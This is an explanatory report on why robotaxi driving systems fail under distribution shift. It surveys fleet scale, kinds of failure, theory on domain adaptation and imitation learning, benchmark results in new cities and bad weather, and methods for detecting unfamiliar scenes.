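# Distribution shift and clustered failures in robotaxi fleets

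## How driverless fleets work and what unfamiliar conditions mean

A robotaxi is a vehicle that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called its automated driving system. Engineers train much of that software on recorded and simulated driving, then install it across a fleet of hundreds or thousands of vehicles. Training cannot cover everything that might happen in a city, so the vehicles sometimes meet conditions that it left out. Because the vehicles share software, data connections and remote support staff, a problem that stops one can stop many others at about the same time.

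### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest fleet in the United States. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. The fleet had about 700 early in 2025, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprinted New York Times report that also puts paid trips at about 500,000 a week. In California, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state utilities regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

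Waymo's vehicles are concentrated in a few places. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg figures of more than 1,200 vehicles around San Francisco, more than 500 in Phoenix and a few dozen in Denver. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports more than 1,000 in Los Angeles. A storm or power cut in one metropolitan area can therefore affect a quarter or more of the company's vehicles.

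Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also runs at large scale. For the third quarter of 2026, Baidu (2026) reported a presence in 30 cities, some of them still test sites, and about 34 million autonomous kilometres (some 21 million miles). Waymo adds around 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). A close comparison is difficult because Baidu gave no fleet total and its "autonomous" kilometres may include some with a safety operator in the car.

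Tesla's fleet is growing fastest, from a small base. On 31 October 2026, Tesla Mag's *Tesla passe les 1 200 robotaxis au Texas* (2026) counted 1,204 Tesla vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles, including 573 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Registration permits a vehicle to run without a driver but does not show that it was in service that day. In California, Tesla's cars still had safety drivers behind the wheel when Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* appeared, so they do not meet this report's definition of a robotaxi.

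Zoox, an Amazon company, is much smaller, with about 100 custom-built vehicles nationwide, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Understanding Robots. But Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026). A July 2026 federal exemption lets the company charge for rides, with a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026).

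### One trip through the system

Suppose a passenger orders a ride across San Francisco on a clear evening. The operator's central computers choose a nearby vehicle and send it the pick-up point over the mobile network. The vehicle then drives itself.

A robotaxi works from its sensors and a map. Cameras supply images, lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, though not every company uses all three. The map typically holds lanes, kerbs and traffic signals. Before Waymo opens in a new city, human drivers map its streets, as El Español describes in the plan for Madrid. The map shows the streets as they were on the day of mapping, so roadworks can make part of it wrong overnight.

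Perception software then turns the raw readings into a description of the scene, including objects such as cyclists and parked vans. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two neural networks that do this work side by side. The first is built for speed and fuses camera, lidar and radar readings over time to locate objects. The second is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini and then tuned on driving data. It interprets scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the lane beside it may be clear but a sensible driver would turn around.

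The software then predicts what other road users are likely to do over the next few moments, such as whether a cyclist will swing out around a van. Planning uses these predictions to choose the vehicle's path and speed. In Waymo's system, a third network, the world decoder, handles both prediction and planning. A separate onboard validation layer checks each planned path before the vehicle follows it. Control, the last step, converts the path into commands for steering, motor and brakes and corrects small errors as they arise.

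The vehicle also stays connected to the operator's staff, who can provide remote assistance, meaning advice or confirmation given from a distance while the vehicle controls its own driving. The vehicle sends a confirmation request to check whether its interpretation of a scene or its planned move is right. Waymo calls the employees who answer these requests "fleet response" agents, Cyprus Mail reports. Such help is routine. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

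### Learned parts and written parts

When the British company Wayve started in 2017, self-driving companies usually divided driving into components and engineered most of them by hand. A programmer would decide, for instance, that the software should store a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal state. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Wayve, Tesla and Waymo all moved away from this approach. Waymo's perception software now learns from data which features of an object to store. Tesla replaced its older code with a network trained "end to end", meaning that engineers compare the system's final driving output with a recorded example and pass the correction back through every part of the network.

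The companies disagree about how many networks a driving system should use. Wayve and Tesla favour a single large one and expect the simpler design to work better as data and computing power grow. Waymo also trains its three networks end to end, but keeps them distinct, partly so that engineers can test each one separately. If a vehicle hits a cone, they can check whether the perception network detected it. Understanding AI suggests that both camps probably exaggerate the difference, and points out that Wayve's design also includes a separate safety subsystem.

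Perception, prediction and much of planning are now usually learned, while control more often uses conventional equations. People also set explicit limits around the networks, such as the edge of the service area, the roads open to the vehicles and the situations in which a vehicle must request confirmation. An operator can change these limits without retraining the networks. In its account, Waymo does not specify whether its validation layer is learned, written by people or a mixture.

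Engineers can read a faulty rule, but a learned network has no line of code such as "treat brown water as road" for them to inspect. Its behaviour in an unfamiliar scene depends on patterns in its training data that nobody chose individually. Either kind of fault is present on every vehicle with the same software release. Waymo's June 2026 recall, over software that failed to recognise closed ramps and work zones on freeways, covered close to the entire fleet, with nearly 3,900 vehicles recalled according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

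### What counts as unfamiliar

In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of thing occurs. A driving system's training data might include many junctions on dry afternoons and very few overturned lorries. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. A fleet trained mostly in the desert around Phoenix would face this shift if it began operating in a city with violent summer storms. Its training data probably included some rain, but far less than the new city gets.

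An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the training data made likely. The Star reports that on 4 July 2026 a man in San Francisco ran into the road in front of a stationary Waymo, put down a firework and lit it, and the vehicle drove over the firework as it exploded. It is a fair guess that this scene was unlike those in Waymo's training data, but outsiders cannot prove it because Waymo does not publish the data.

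A shift can occur even when no single input is strange. Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, and one dead signal is manageable. A blackout across a third of a city makes dead signals much more common, so the staff who answer the vehicles' confirmation requests receive more of them, even if each junction looks much like the last.

An edge case is a rare situation, often a rare combination of ordinary elements, that the system handles badly or was not designed for. Understanding AI gives the example of a police officer directing traffic around a crashed car. Officers, crashes and queues of traffic are all fairly common, but together they require the vehicle to read hand signals and predict what other drivers, who are improvising, will do.

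Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet would encounter a situation that arises once in a million miles about 50 times a quarter, and there may be thousands of such situations. A Waymo spokesperson told The Star that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded. Even if that is true, the total number could still rise. The fleet is almost six times its size in early 2025, so if mileage per vehicle is similar, the rate would have to fall by more than 80 per cent to keep the total level.

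The term "edge case" is disputed because it can make a failure sound like bad luck. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Star that some of these cases are "not necessarily edge cases for transportation". Marathons and street festivals are common on weekends in large cities. In a July 2026 letter, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US road safety regulator NHTSA, made the same objection about emergency scenes. The objection is sound, because situations that are rare in a company's training data may be common on the street.

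An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. For example, Waymo had opened freeways to its vehicles in only five of its 13 operating areas when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states as well. These restrictions shrank the domain, although the vehicles were still physically able to enter freeways.

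The design domain, which the company or a regulator declares, is different from the training distribution, which depends on what the data happen to contain. For example, a freeway work zone can be well inside the declared domain but rare in the training data.

When a vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. A robotaxi that loses a sensor, for example, might pull in at the kerb, switch on its hazard lights and wait. Stopping is a sound default for one vehicle on a quiet street, but stopping in the middle of a junction shifts some of the risk onto everyone behind, including any ambulance.

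### Four kinds of failure

Reports of robotaxi trouble tend to run several different failures together. Four kinds recur, and their remedies have little in common.

In one type of failure, the vehicle misreads an unfamiliar scene and keeps driving. In the autumn of 2026, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The California regulator cited this incident, among others, for its freeway ban. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Star that the cars often do not recognise that they are in trouble, so they do not ask for help.

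(b) The vehicle's software registers a difficulty, and the vehicle stops until a person confirms the next move or the scene clears. If the answer comes within a few seconds, hardly anyone notices. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, many requests for confirmation arrived at once and the answers were late.

(c) The vehicle stops because a connection or a central service has failed, though the street may be entirely ordinary. On the night of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go vehicles stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan, and Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure. A system failure could mean a crashed server, a lost network link or a fault in the onboard software, so Wuhan is a probable but unconfirmed example of this kind.

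(d) The vehicle is blocked by traffic or other stopped vehicles. It may have interpreted the scene correctly but have nowhere to go. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, several Waymos ran out of battery in San Francisco's gridlock, and tow trucks could not reach them.

Only (a) and (b) are distribution shift in the strict sense, and even they can have another cause, such as a badly written rule or a confirmation check that the operator set too cautiously. More varied training data might help with (a) and (b), but it would not fix a failed server or free a vehicle boxed in on all sides, which can't move until the street clears.

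A single event can involve all four, as the July fireworks nearly did. At least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks, while others stalled more than two hours before the show began and then sat in traffic they had helped create. Waymo blamed "a number of factors." A driver stuck behind a stopped robotaxi can't tell whether it is waiting for an answer or has lost its connection or battery power. Distinguishing these causes requires the operator's logs, which operators release selectively, so the cause of some mass stoppages remains unknown.

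## Why learned driving systems fail on unseen combinations

A driving network learns from examples that pair an input x with a right answer y. The input is everything the software receives at one moment (camera images, lidar readings, the map), and the answer might be the path a careful driver would take. Passenger trips follow a different distribution of x and y from the training data. Training makes errors rare on the training distribution, but it doesn't ensure that they are rare on passenger trips unless the two distributions are alike.

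### Two ways the street can differ from the data

A distribution over pairs of inputs x and answers y can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Snow makes white road surfaces common, but a car must still brake for a pedestrian on a white road. The network was trained on too few such images. In conditional shift, p(y|x) changes, so an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. Tian (2024) calls this "posterior drift" in *Lecture 2*. For example, a green light nearly always means go, but a driver must stop if a police officer in the junction holds up a hand.

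Whether the officer counts as conditional shift depends on what x contains. If the planning software receives the raised hand along with the green light, the input is new and has its own right answer, so the shift is covariate. But if the perception software passes on only "green light, person in junction", the planner may receive the same input as on an ordinary day but need a different answer, which is conditional shift. More training of the planner can't fix this, because it never receives the detail it needs. The same problem can arise between countries. A car on an empty two-way road should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, and a network without a map or location may be unable to tell which applies.

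### A limit on the loss, and its gaps

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from the conditions it learned in (the source) to new ones (the target):

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often the classifier is wrong in conditions like those it was trained on. Developers can measure it on recordings they kept out of the training set.

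The divergence measures how far the two sets of inputs differ in ways that matter to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in the source than in the target, or the reverse. The divergence is twice the largest such gap between disagreement rates for any pair, so a change that no classifier in the family responds to does not increase it. Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers in the new city. In a closely related method from the same paper, they train a classifier to tell source recordings from target recordings, and the better it does, the larger the divergence.

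The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on both domains. It is large when the correct answers in the two domains conflict. Suppose the task is to choose a lane from pictures of empty roads, and the pictures from Boston and Singapore look identical. The divergence is zero, but cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Every classifier that is correct in one city is therefore wrong in the other, so λ is 1 and the limit allows total failure.

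With invented figures of 1 per cent for source error, 0.2 for divergence and 2 per cent for λ, the target error is at most 13 per cent. It could be zero, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. Developers can't measure λ without correct labels for target data, which they usually lack. The bound also applies to average error, so a classifier could satisfy it and still fail every time on one rare kind of scene.

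The theorem helps explain what makes moving a robotaxi fleet to a new city risky, but nobody can use it to certify the fleet there. The proof covers yes-or-no classification of independent samples, whereas a vehicle chooses a continuous path and each move affects its next input. Estimating the divergence from finite recordings also adds an error term that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For a VC dimension of one million and a billion recordings from each domain, this term alone is about 0.83, on a scale where 1 means always wrong. Driving networks often have tens of millions of adjustable parameters or more.

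### Why rare combinations keep turning up

Unusual combinations accumulate quickly. Suppose engineers list 20 unusual conditions, such as heavy rain, a dead traffic signal and a lorry unloading in the lane, each present on 1 per cent of trips, independently of the others. A fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week, about Waymo's figure, would meet each condition 5,000 times a week and any given pair about 50 times. A given triple would occur once in a million trips, or about once every two weeks.

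But there are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions from 20. Together, these combinations would occur about 570 times a week, or about 80 times a day. They would occur on roughly 500 trips a week, because a trip with four or more conditions contains several combinations of three.

Sets of four conditions are harder to learn from. Any given set would arise about once in four years, but there are 4,845 possible sets, so the fleet would encounter about 24 of them every week. A full year of recordings from the whole fleet would contain no example of around three-quarters of these sets. A real list would have many more than 20 conditions, and the number of possible sets grows much faster than the list.

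Most combinations are probably harmless, because a network that can handle rain and a parked lorry separately will often handle them together. Combinations are dangerous when the conditions interact, such as when darkness hides a flooded lane.

Real conditions are also correlated. A storm can bring heavy rain, flooded lanes and dead signals at once, and a blackout puts out street lamps and traffic signals together. Suppose it rains heavily on 1 per cent of trips, and that a fifth of those trips encounter a flooded lane and, separately, a fifth encounter a dead signal. All three then occur on one trip in 2,500, which is 400 times the independent estimate. That averages 200 trips a week, but there might be hundreds on one stormy day and then none for weeks. Engineers who multiply frequencies from ordinary weeks will badly underestimate how often such combinations occur and how many vehicles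 encounter them at the same time.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested combinations of unfamiliar conditions in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They trained small driving networks in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings, using only a rural road on a dry summer day with no road users other than cars. They then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or type of road user, up to three at a time. One network, a vision transformer (a common design for processing images), succeeded on every run in its training conditions. Its success rate fell to 63 per cent after one change, 56 per cent after two and 49 per cent after three.

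The separate effects of two changes were a poor guide to their combined effect. Averaged across models, switching from countryside to city cut success by about 31 per cent, and so did switching from day to night. Making both switches cut it by 29 per cent, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because street lighting makes useful edges more visible. But switching from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81 per cent. Each run lasted less than seven seconds, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform over whole trips.

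### How a vehicle leaves its own training data

A vehicle's own errors cause some unfamiliar situations. In imitation learning, engineers train a network to copy recorded human driving, and most recordings show a car near the middle of its lane. If the network steers slightly wide, the next image shows the lane from an angle that is rare in the training data. The network is then more likely to make another error, which may carry the vehicle further from the middle.

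*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the worst case, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the chance that the network makes a mistake at each step, measured in the situations that the human driver meets, and let T be the number of steps. If the penalty for a bad step is at most 1, the network's total penalty can exceed the human's by up to εT². T is squared because the network has T chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T later steps.

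If ε = 0.001 and T = 100, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the extra loss can reach εT² = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If a mistake never led to another, the extra loss would be εT = 0.1.

The smaller figure applies only if the error rate holds in the situations the network itself reaches, as well as those in the human's recordings, and if recovery is possible. If an expert took over straight after a mistake, the extra loss from that mistake would have to stay below some fixed amount u, which makes the limit uεT. On a wide, quiet road, u is small because a driver can steer back within a second or two. A vehicle that has driven past the cones into a closed ramp may have no quick way out, so u is larger and the guarantee weaker.

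Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to add the missing situations to the training data. Engineers first train a network on the expert's driving. They then let the network drive and record the situations it gets into, including its mistakes. The expert marks what they would have done in each situation. The engineers add these answers to the original data, train a new network on everything, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the version that does best in validation. Given enough rounds, at least one version has an extra penalty that grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as recovery is possible.

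The original DAgger experiments used a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms no one. Developers can run a half-trained network on public roads only with a safety driver; otherwise, they have to use a simulator. DAgger also covers only the situations that arise while engineers are collecting data. Data from dry roads in Phoenix can teach a vehicle to return to its lane there, but it won't include examples of driving in snow.

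### Losses in new cities and countries

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) was an early large test with real traffic. It contains 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. A model receives five seconds of traffic and predicts where the surrounding vehicles will go over the next five. The researchers trained their models on Moscow scenes without rain or snow. They tested them on similar Moscow scenes and on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, with wet and snowy weather left in.

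The simplest model could predict up to five paths for each vehicle, and the researchers scored only the closest. That path's average distance from the true one rose by 31 per cent, from 0.83 metres in Moscow to 1.08 metres in the new cities. The error at the end of the five seconds rose from 1.73 to 2.42 metres. The most accurate version by average distance combined five models, and its error still rose by 26 per cent. City and weather changed together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) still uses the dataset to test ways to detect a shift.

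Some common tests don't measure this loss. NuScenes is a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard NuScenes protocol trains and tests models on both cities. A high score is therefore no evidence of how well a model would perform in a third city. *CityGen* proposes a stricter test that trains on all the Singapore scenes and evaluates on all the Boston ones.

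*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop in performance for a move between countries. The researchers trained a driving policy to imitate recordings from Boston and ran it in simulated Singapore traffic, where it reached its goal in only 42 per cent of the nine-second scenes. The policy receives lane layouts and the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so unfamiliar buildings or colours cannot explain the failures. The likely reasons are road layout, left-hand traffic and the behaviour of other vehicles.

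The same team then let copies of the policy drive among one another on the Singapore map. The policy earned a reward for reaching its goal and lost points for collisions and for leaving the road. Another penalty kept it close to the human-like driving it had learned in Boston. After this, it succeeded in more than 90 per cent of scenes without any recordings of driving in Singapore. That is encouraging for expansion, since an operator can buy or make a map before opening a service. However, the policy still failed in up to a tenth of scenes that last only nine seconds, and the test did not include the errors of real cameras.

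Camera-based planners have improved less. *RoCA* (2025) adds a module to these planners to make them more robust in unfamiliar cities. When one of them, SparseDrive, was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the module reduced the average path error from 0.544 to 0.492 metres and the collision rate from 0.114 to 0.096 per cent.

### Losses in fog and snow

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests six end-to-end planners on nuScenes images with artificial fog and snow added at the highest severity setting. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports a similar test of a driving system based on a vision-language model. The table gives each model's average distance from the human driver's path, followed by its collision rate.

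| Model | Source | Clear images | Heavy fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | Fang and colleagues | 3.28 m, 1.61% | 5.77 m, 5.38% | 7.69 m, 6.58% |
| UniAD | Fang and colleagues | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 1.18 m, 0.97% |
| DiffusionDrive | Fang and colleagues | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 1.03 m, 0.40% |
| CoIRL-AD | Fang and colleagues | 0.63 m, 0.18% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.64 m, 0.53% |
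| DriveVLM | *RoboDriveVLM* | 0.69 m, 0.29% | 0.82 m, 0.45% | 0.92 m, 0.49% |

CoIRL-AD's collision rate doubled in fog and almost tripled in snow, even though its path error hardly changed. Average distance from the human's path is therefore an unreliable measure on its own, because a path can be close on average and still lead to a collision with another vehicle.

These tests probably miss some of the danger because they are "open loop", meaning that the software proposes a path but the recorded car follows the one the human drove, so one error cannot lead to the next. They may also exaggerate the danger, because the human drove in clear weather and a planner that sensibly slowed down for the artificial fog would score worse.

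Fang and colleagues also tried to repair the planners during the drive, a technique called test-time adaptation. Their method adjusts fewer than one in 4,000 of a network's parameters. It favours changes that make the perception outputs more confident, and keeps an adjustment only if it would have improved the network's prediction of the car's latest position. On average, this recovered 58 per cent of the lost path accuracy in fog and 26 per cent in snow, but it reversed only 23 per cent of the increase in collisions in fog and 20 per cent in snow. Confidence is an imperfect guide because a network can become more certain of a wrong reading. A robotaxi operator would also soon have every vehicle running parameters that nobody had tested.

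### Whether larger models remove the problem

Wayve and Tesla are relying on scale, and there is evidence that broad training helps. Mallak and Maalouf repeated their simulator tests with image features from foundation models, large networks that other researchers had trained on huge, general image collections. The success rate stayed between 82 and 90 per cent after one, two or three changes, while the best small network's rate fell to 49 per cent.

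Oddly, the version with the highest average succeeded on only 61 per cent of daytime runs on city streets, compared with 85 per cent at night. It also took more than two seconds to process each image, which is far too slow for driving. A version with a faster foundation model took about 40 milliseconds and was almost as robust.

Experience on real roads supports this. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues report that Wayve's large models could drive in new cities that resembled their training data, but that Wayve still had to collect local demonstrations where traffic patterns were distinctly different.

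Reasoning models write out an explanation before they choose a path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both of NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, a reasoning model with ten billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded scenes. The model's average path error rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres in dense artificial fog, and to 2.30 metres under the heaviest image noise. The error was higher when the researchers suppressed the written explanation, and they put the average benefit of reasoning at 11.8 per cent. They acknowledge that this comparison also changed how much text the model could generate, so reasoning may not account for the whole benefit.

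The explanations were less stable than the averages suggest. Dense fog changed them in 34 per cent of scenes and the heaviest noise in 53 per cent, although these figures include changes of a single word. When the explanation changed, the planned path moved about five times as far from the original as when the explanation stayed the same. The new explanation might leave out the car in front and describe the road as clear. This test was open loop too, so it can't show whether the vehicle would have recovered.

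Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, ran a harder test in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the software controls the car, so its errors affect what happens next. They built 100 pairs of short routes with the same location and traffic, one containing a familiar situation and the other an altered version of it. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones, in relative terms. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, the largest relative drop of any model that worked from sensors. Orion, which also contains a language model, had the smallest relative drop, but it completed only 52 per cent of the familiar routes.

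The individual failures suggest shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. PlanT 2.0 steered around roadworks perfectly until the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, and then its score fell from 100 to 0. Perception errors cannot explain the drop, because the simulator gave the network the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ failed in the opposite case, when the main warning sign was missing. Both networks had apparently learned the usual arrangement of a work zone instead of the general rule that a blocked lane is impassable, so they could fail on a new combination of objects even though they had encountered each one before.

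SimLingo collided with people walking along the road in 87 per cent of the runs that included them, and its written output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. When both lanes were blocked, models tended to keep following the lane instead of stopping. By contrast, a hand-written driving program lost less than 2 per cent of its success rate across the whole test. This is weak evidence for hand-written rules in general, because the researchers had extended the program to handle these scenarios and gave it perfect information about its surroundings.

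Gerstenecker and colleagues' results also suggest that broad training helps most when something looks unfamiliar but calls for a familiar response. The performance of the four strongest models fell by only 7 per cent when the car had to slow or stop as usual for something that looked different, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, but by 54 per cent when the situation called for behaviour that was rare in the training data. A larger collection of images can teach a network what a zebra looks like, but it may contain few examples of how to drive behind people walking in the lane.

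*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) found that using a vision-language model to guide a driving policy's training can make failures less severe without making them less frequent. It trained the policy in one simulated town and tested it in four others. The policy completed 5.8 per cent of its tasks on average, against 14.3 per cent for the best competing method. When it collided, its average speed was about 5 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the competitors.

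Larger models reduce the loss from distribution shift, sometimes by a lot, but none of these tests shows that they eliminate it. None of the tests used the complete software of a commercial robotaxi, which learns from far more driving and has additional safety checks. However, Waymo's software includes a vision-language model and was still recalled in June 2026 over closed ramps and work zones. Outsiders cannot tell which part of the software was at fault.

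## How a vehicle can detect that a situation is unfamiliar

Training has not yet eliminated every failure on unfamiliar scenes, so a robotaxi also needs to detect such scenes as it drives. Most detectors compute a single number, called a score, from data the vehicle already has, such as a camera image or the output of a neural network. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the vehicle can slow down, stop or request help.

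Engineers rarely have examples of the scenes they most want to catch, so they usually set the threshold with ordinary recordings. They might choose a threshold that lets 95 per cent of these recordings pass, which sets the false-alarm rate in familiar conditions at about 5 per cent. They still don't know how many unfamiliar scenes the vehicle will fail to flag.

Researchers test a detector on images they have chosen to be unfamiliar. One common metric, FPR95, is the share of these images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Another, AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so random guessing would give 50 per cent. Papers on driving anomalies often report recall (the share of anomalies caught) and specificity (the share of normal scenes that raise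 no alarm).

### Softmax confidence and energy

The simplest detector uses the confidence of a classifier, such as a network that labels objects as cars, cyclists or pedestrians. For an input x, the network computes a number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each label i. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The detector uses the largest probability that the network assigns to any class as its score, and raises an alarm if the score is too low. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the probabilities.

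Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network gives logits of 10, 2 and 1 for an ordinary car, and 5, −3 and −4 for an overturned boat trailer (these figures are invented). Every logit is 5 lower for the trailer, so the evidence for every label is weaker. But the differences between them are the same, so softmax gives the top label a probability of 99.95 per cent both times.

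Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is an adjustable constant, often 1. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so high energy triggers the alarm. In the invented example, the car's energy is about −10 and the trailer's is about −5, so any threshold between those values separates them. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

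Across six sets of unfamiliar images, FPR95 averaged 51 per cent with softmax and 33 per cent with energy, so energy still let through a third of them. AUROC was only one point higher with energy, at 91.9 per cent, and softmax had the better AUROC on two of the six sets. When Liu and colleagues trained the network further, using a large collection of assorted web images as unfamiliar examples, FPR95 fell to 3.3 per cent. A robotaxi operator could do the same, but could not be sure that the unfamiliar situations its vehicles met later would resemble the training examples.

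Both scores need a classifier, so they don't work on a planning network that outputs a path instead of labels. They also fail when something unfamiliar looks very similar to an object the classifier knows. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van could produce a high logit for "cyclist", which would result in high confidence and low energy.

### Distance from past driving

Inside a network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features, and images that the network treats as similar have similar features. A detector can store the features of ordinary driving and measure how far a new image is from them. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common measures. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average of the training features, adjusted for how widely they spread in each direction:

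d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the new image's features, μ is the average of the training features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes their spread. The alternative is the distance to the k-th nearest stored example, which doesn't require the training features to roughly follow a normal distribution. For either measure, engineers can set the threshold by scoring ordinary recordings left out of the stored set.

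Features record appearance as well as meaning, which causes false alarms. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested several detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, on scenes based on real failures, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. A Mahalanobis detector caught 40 per cent of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of normal scenes. A detector using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, caught 86 per cent, with false alarms on 5 per cent.

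But those stored examples included the test routes. When the researchers stored only examples from other routes, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose to 57 per cent, because a new street looks different even if nothing on it affects driving. An operator opening in a new city would have the same problem until it had stored enough examples from local driving.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, typically from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The networks should give similar answers on familiar scenes, where the training data constrain them all, but they are freer to differ on unfamiliar ones. The vehicle can therefore use their disagreement as a score for how unfamiliar a scene is.

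Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a driving planner around this idea and called it robust imitative planning. Each network k, with parameters θₖ, estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a path y in a scene x. The detector's score is the variance of these estimates across the ensemble:

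u(y) = Varₖ[log q(y|x; θₖ)]

The ensemble also helps to choose the path. In an unfamiliar scene, a single network may rate a disastrous path highly. The cautious version of robust imitative planning scores each path by its lowest rating from any network, then picks the path with the highest score. Suppose three networks rate path A at 9, 1 and 8, and path B at 6, 5 and 6. The cautious version chooses B. A milder version uses the average rating and would choose A.

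To test the planner, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. They trained every model on the autopilot's driving in one town, then tested it on features the town lacked, including roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| CARNOVEL task | Single network | Ensemble, average rating | Ensemble, lowest rating |
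|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Each task had only 40 to 70 runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. The planner also failed most of the roundabout runs. The ensemble was more clearly useful as a warning signal. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the score from four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's variance helped predict the crash, but a single network's estimate of its path did not.

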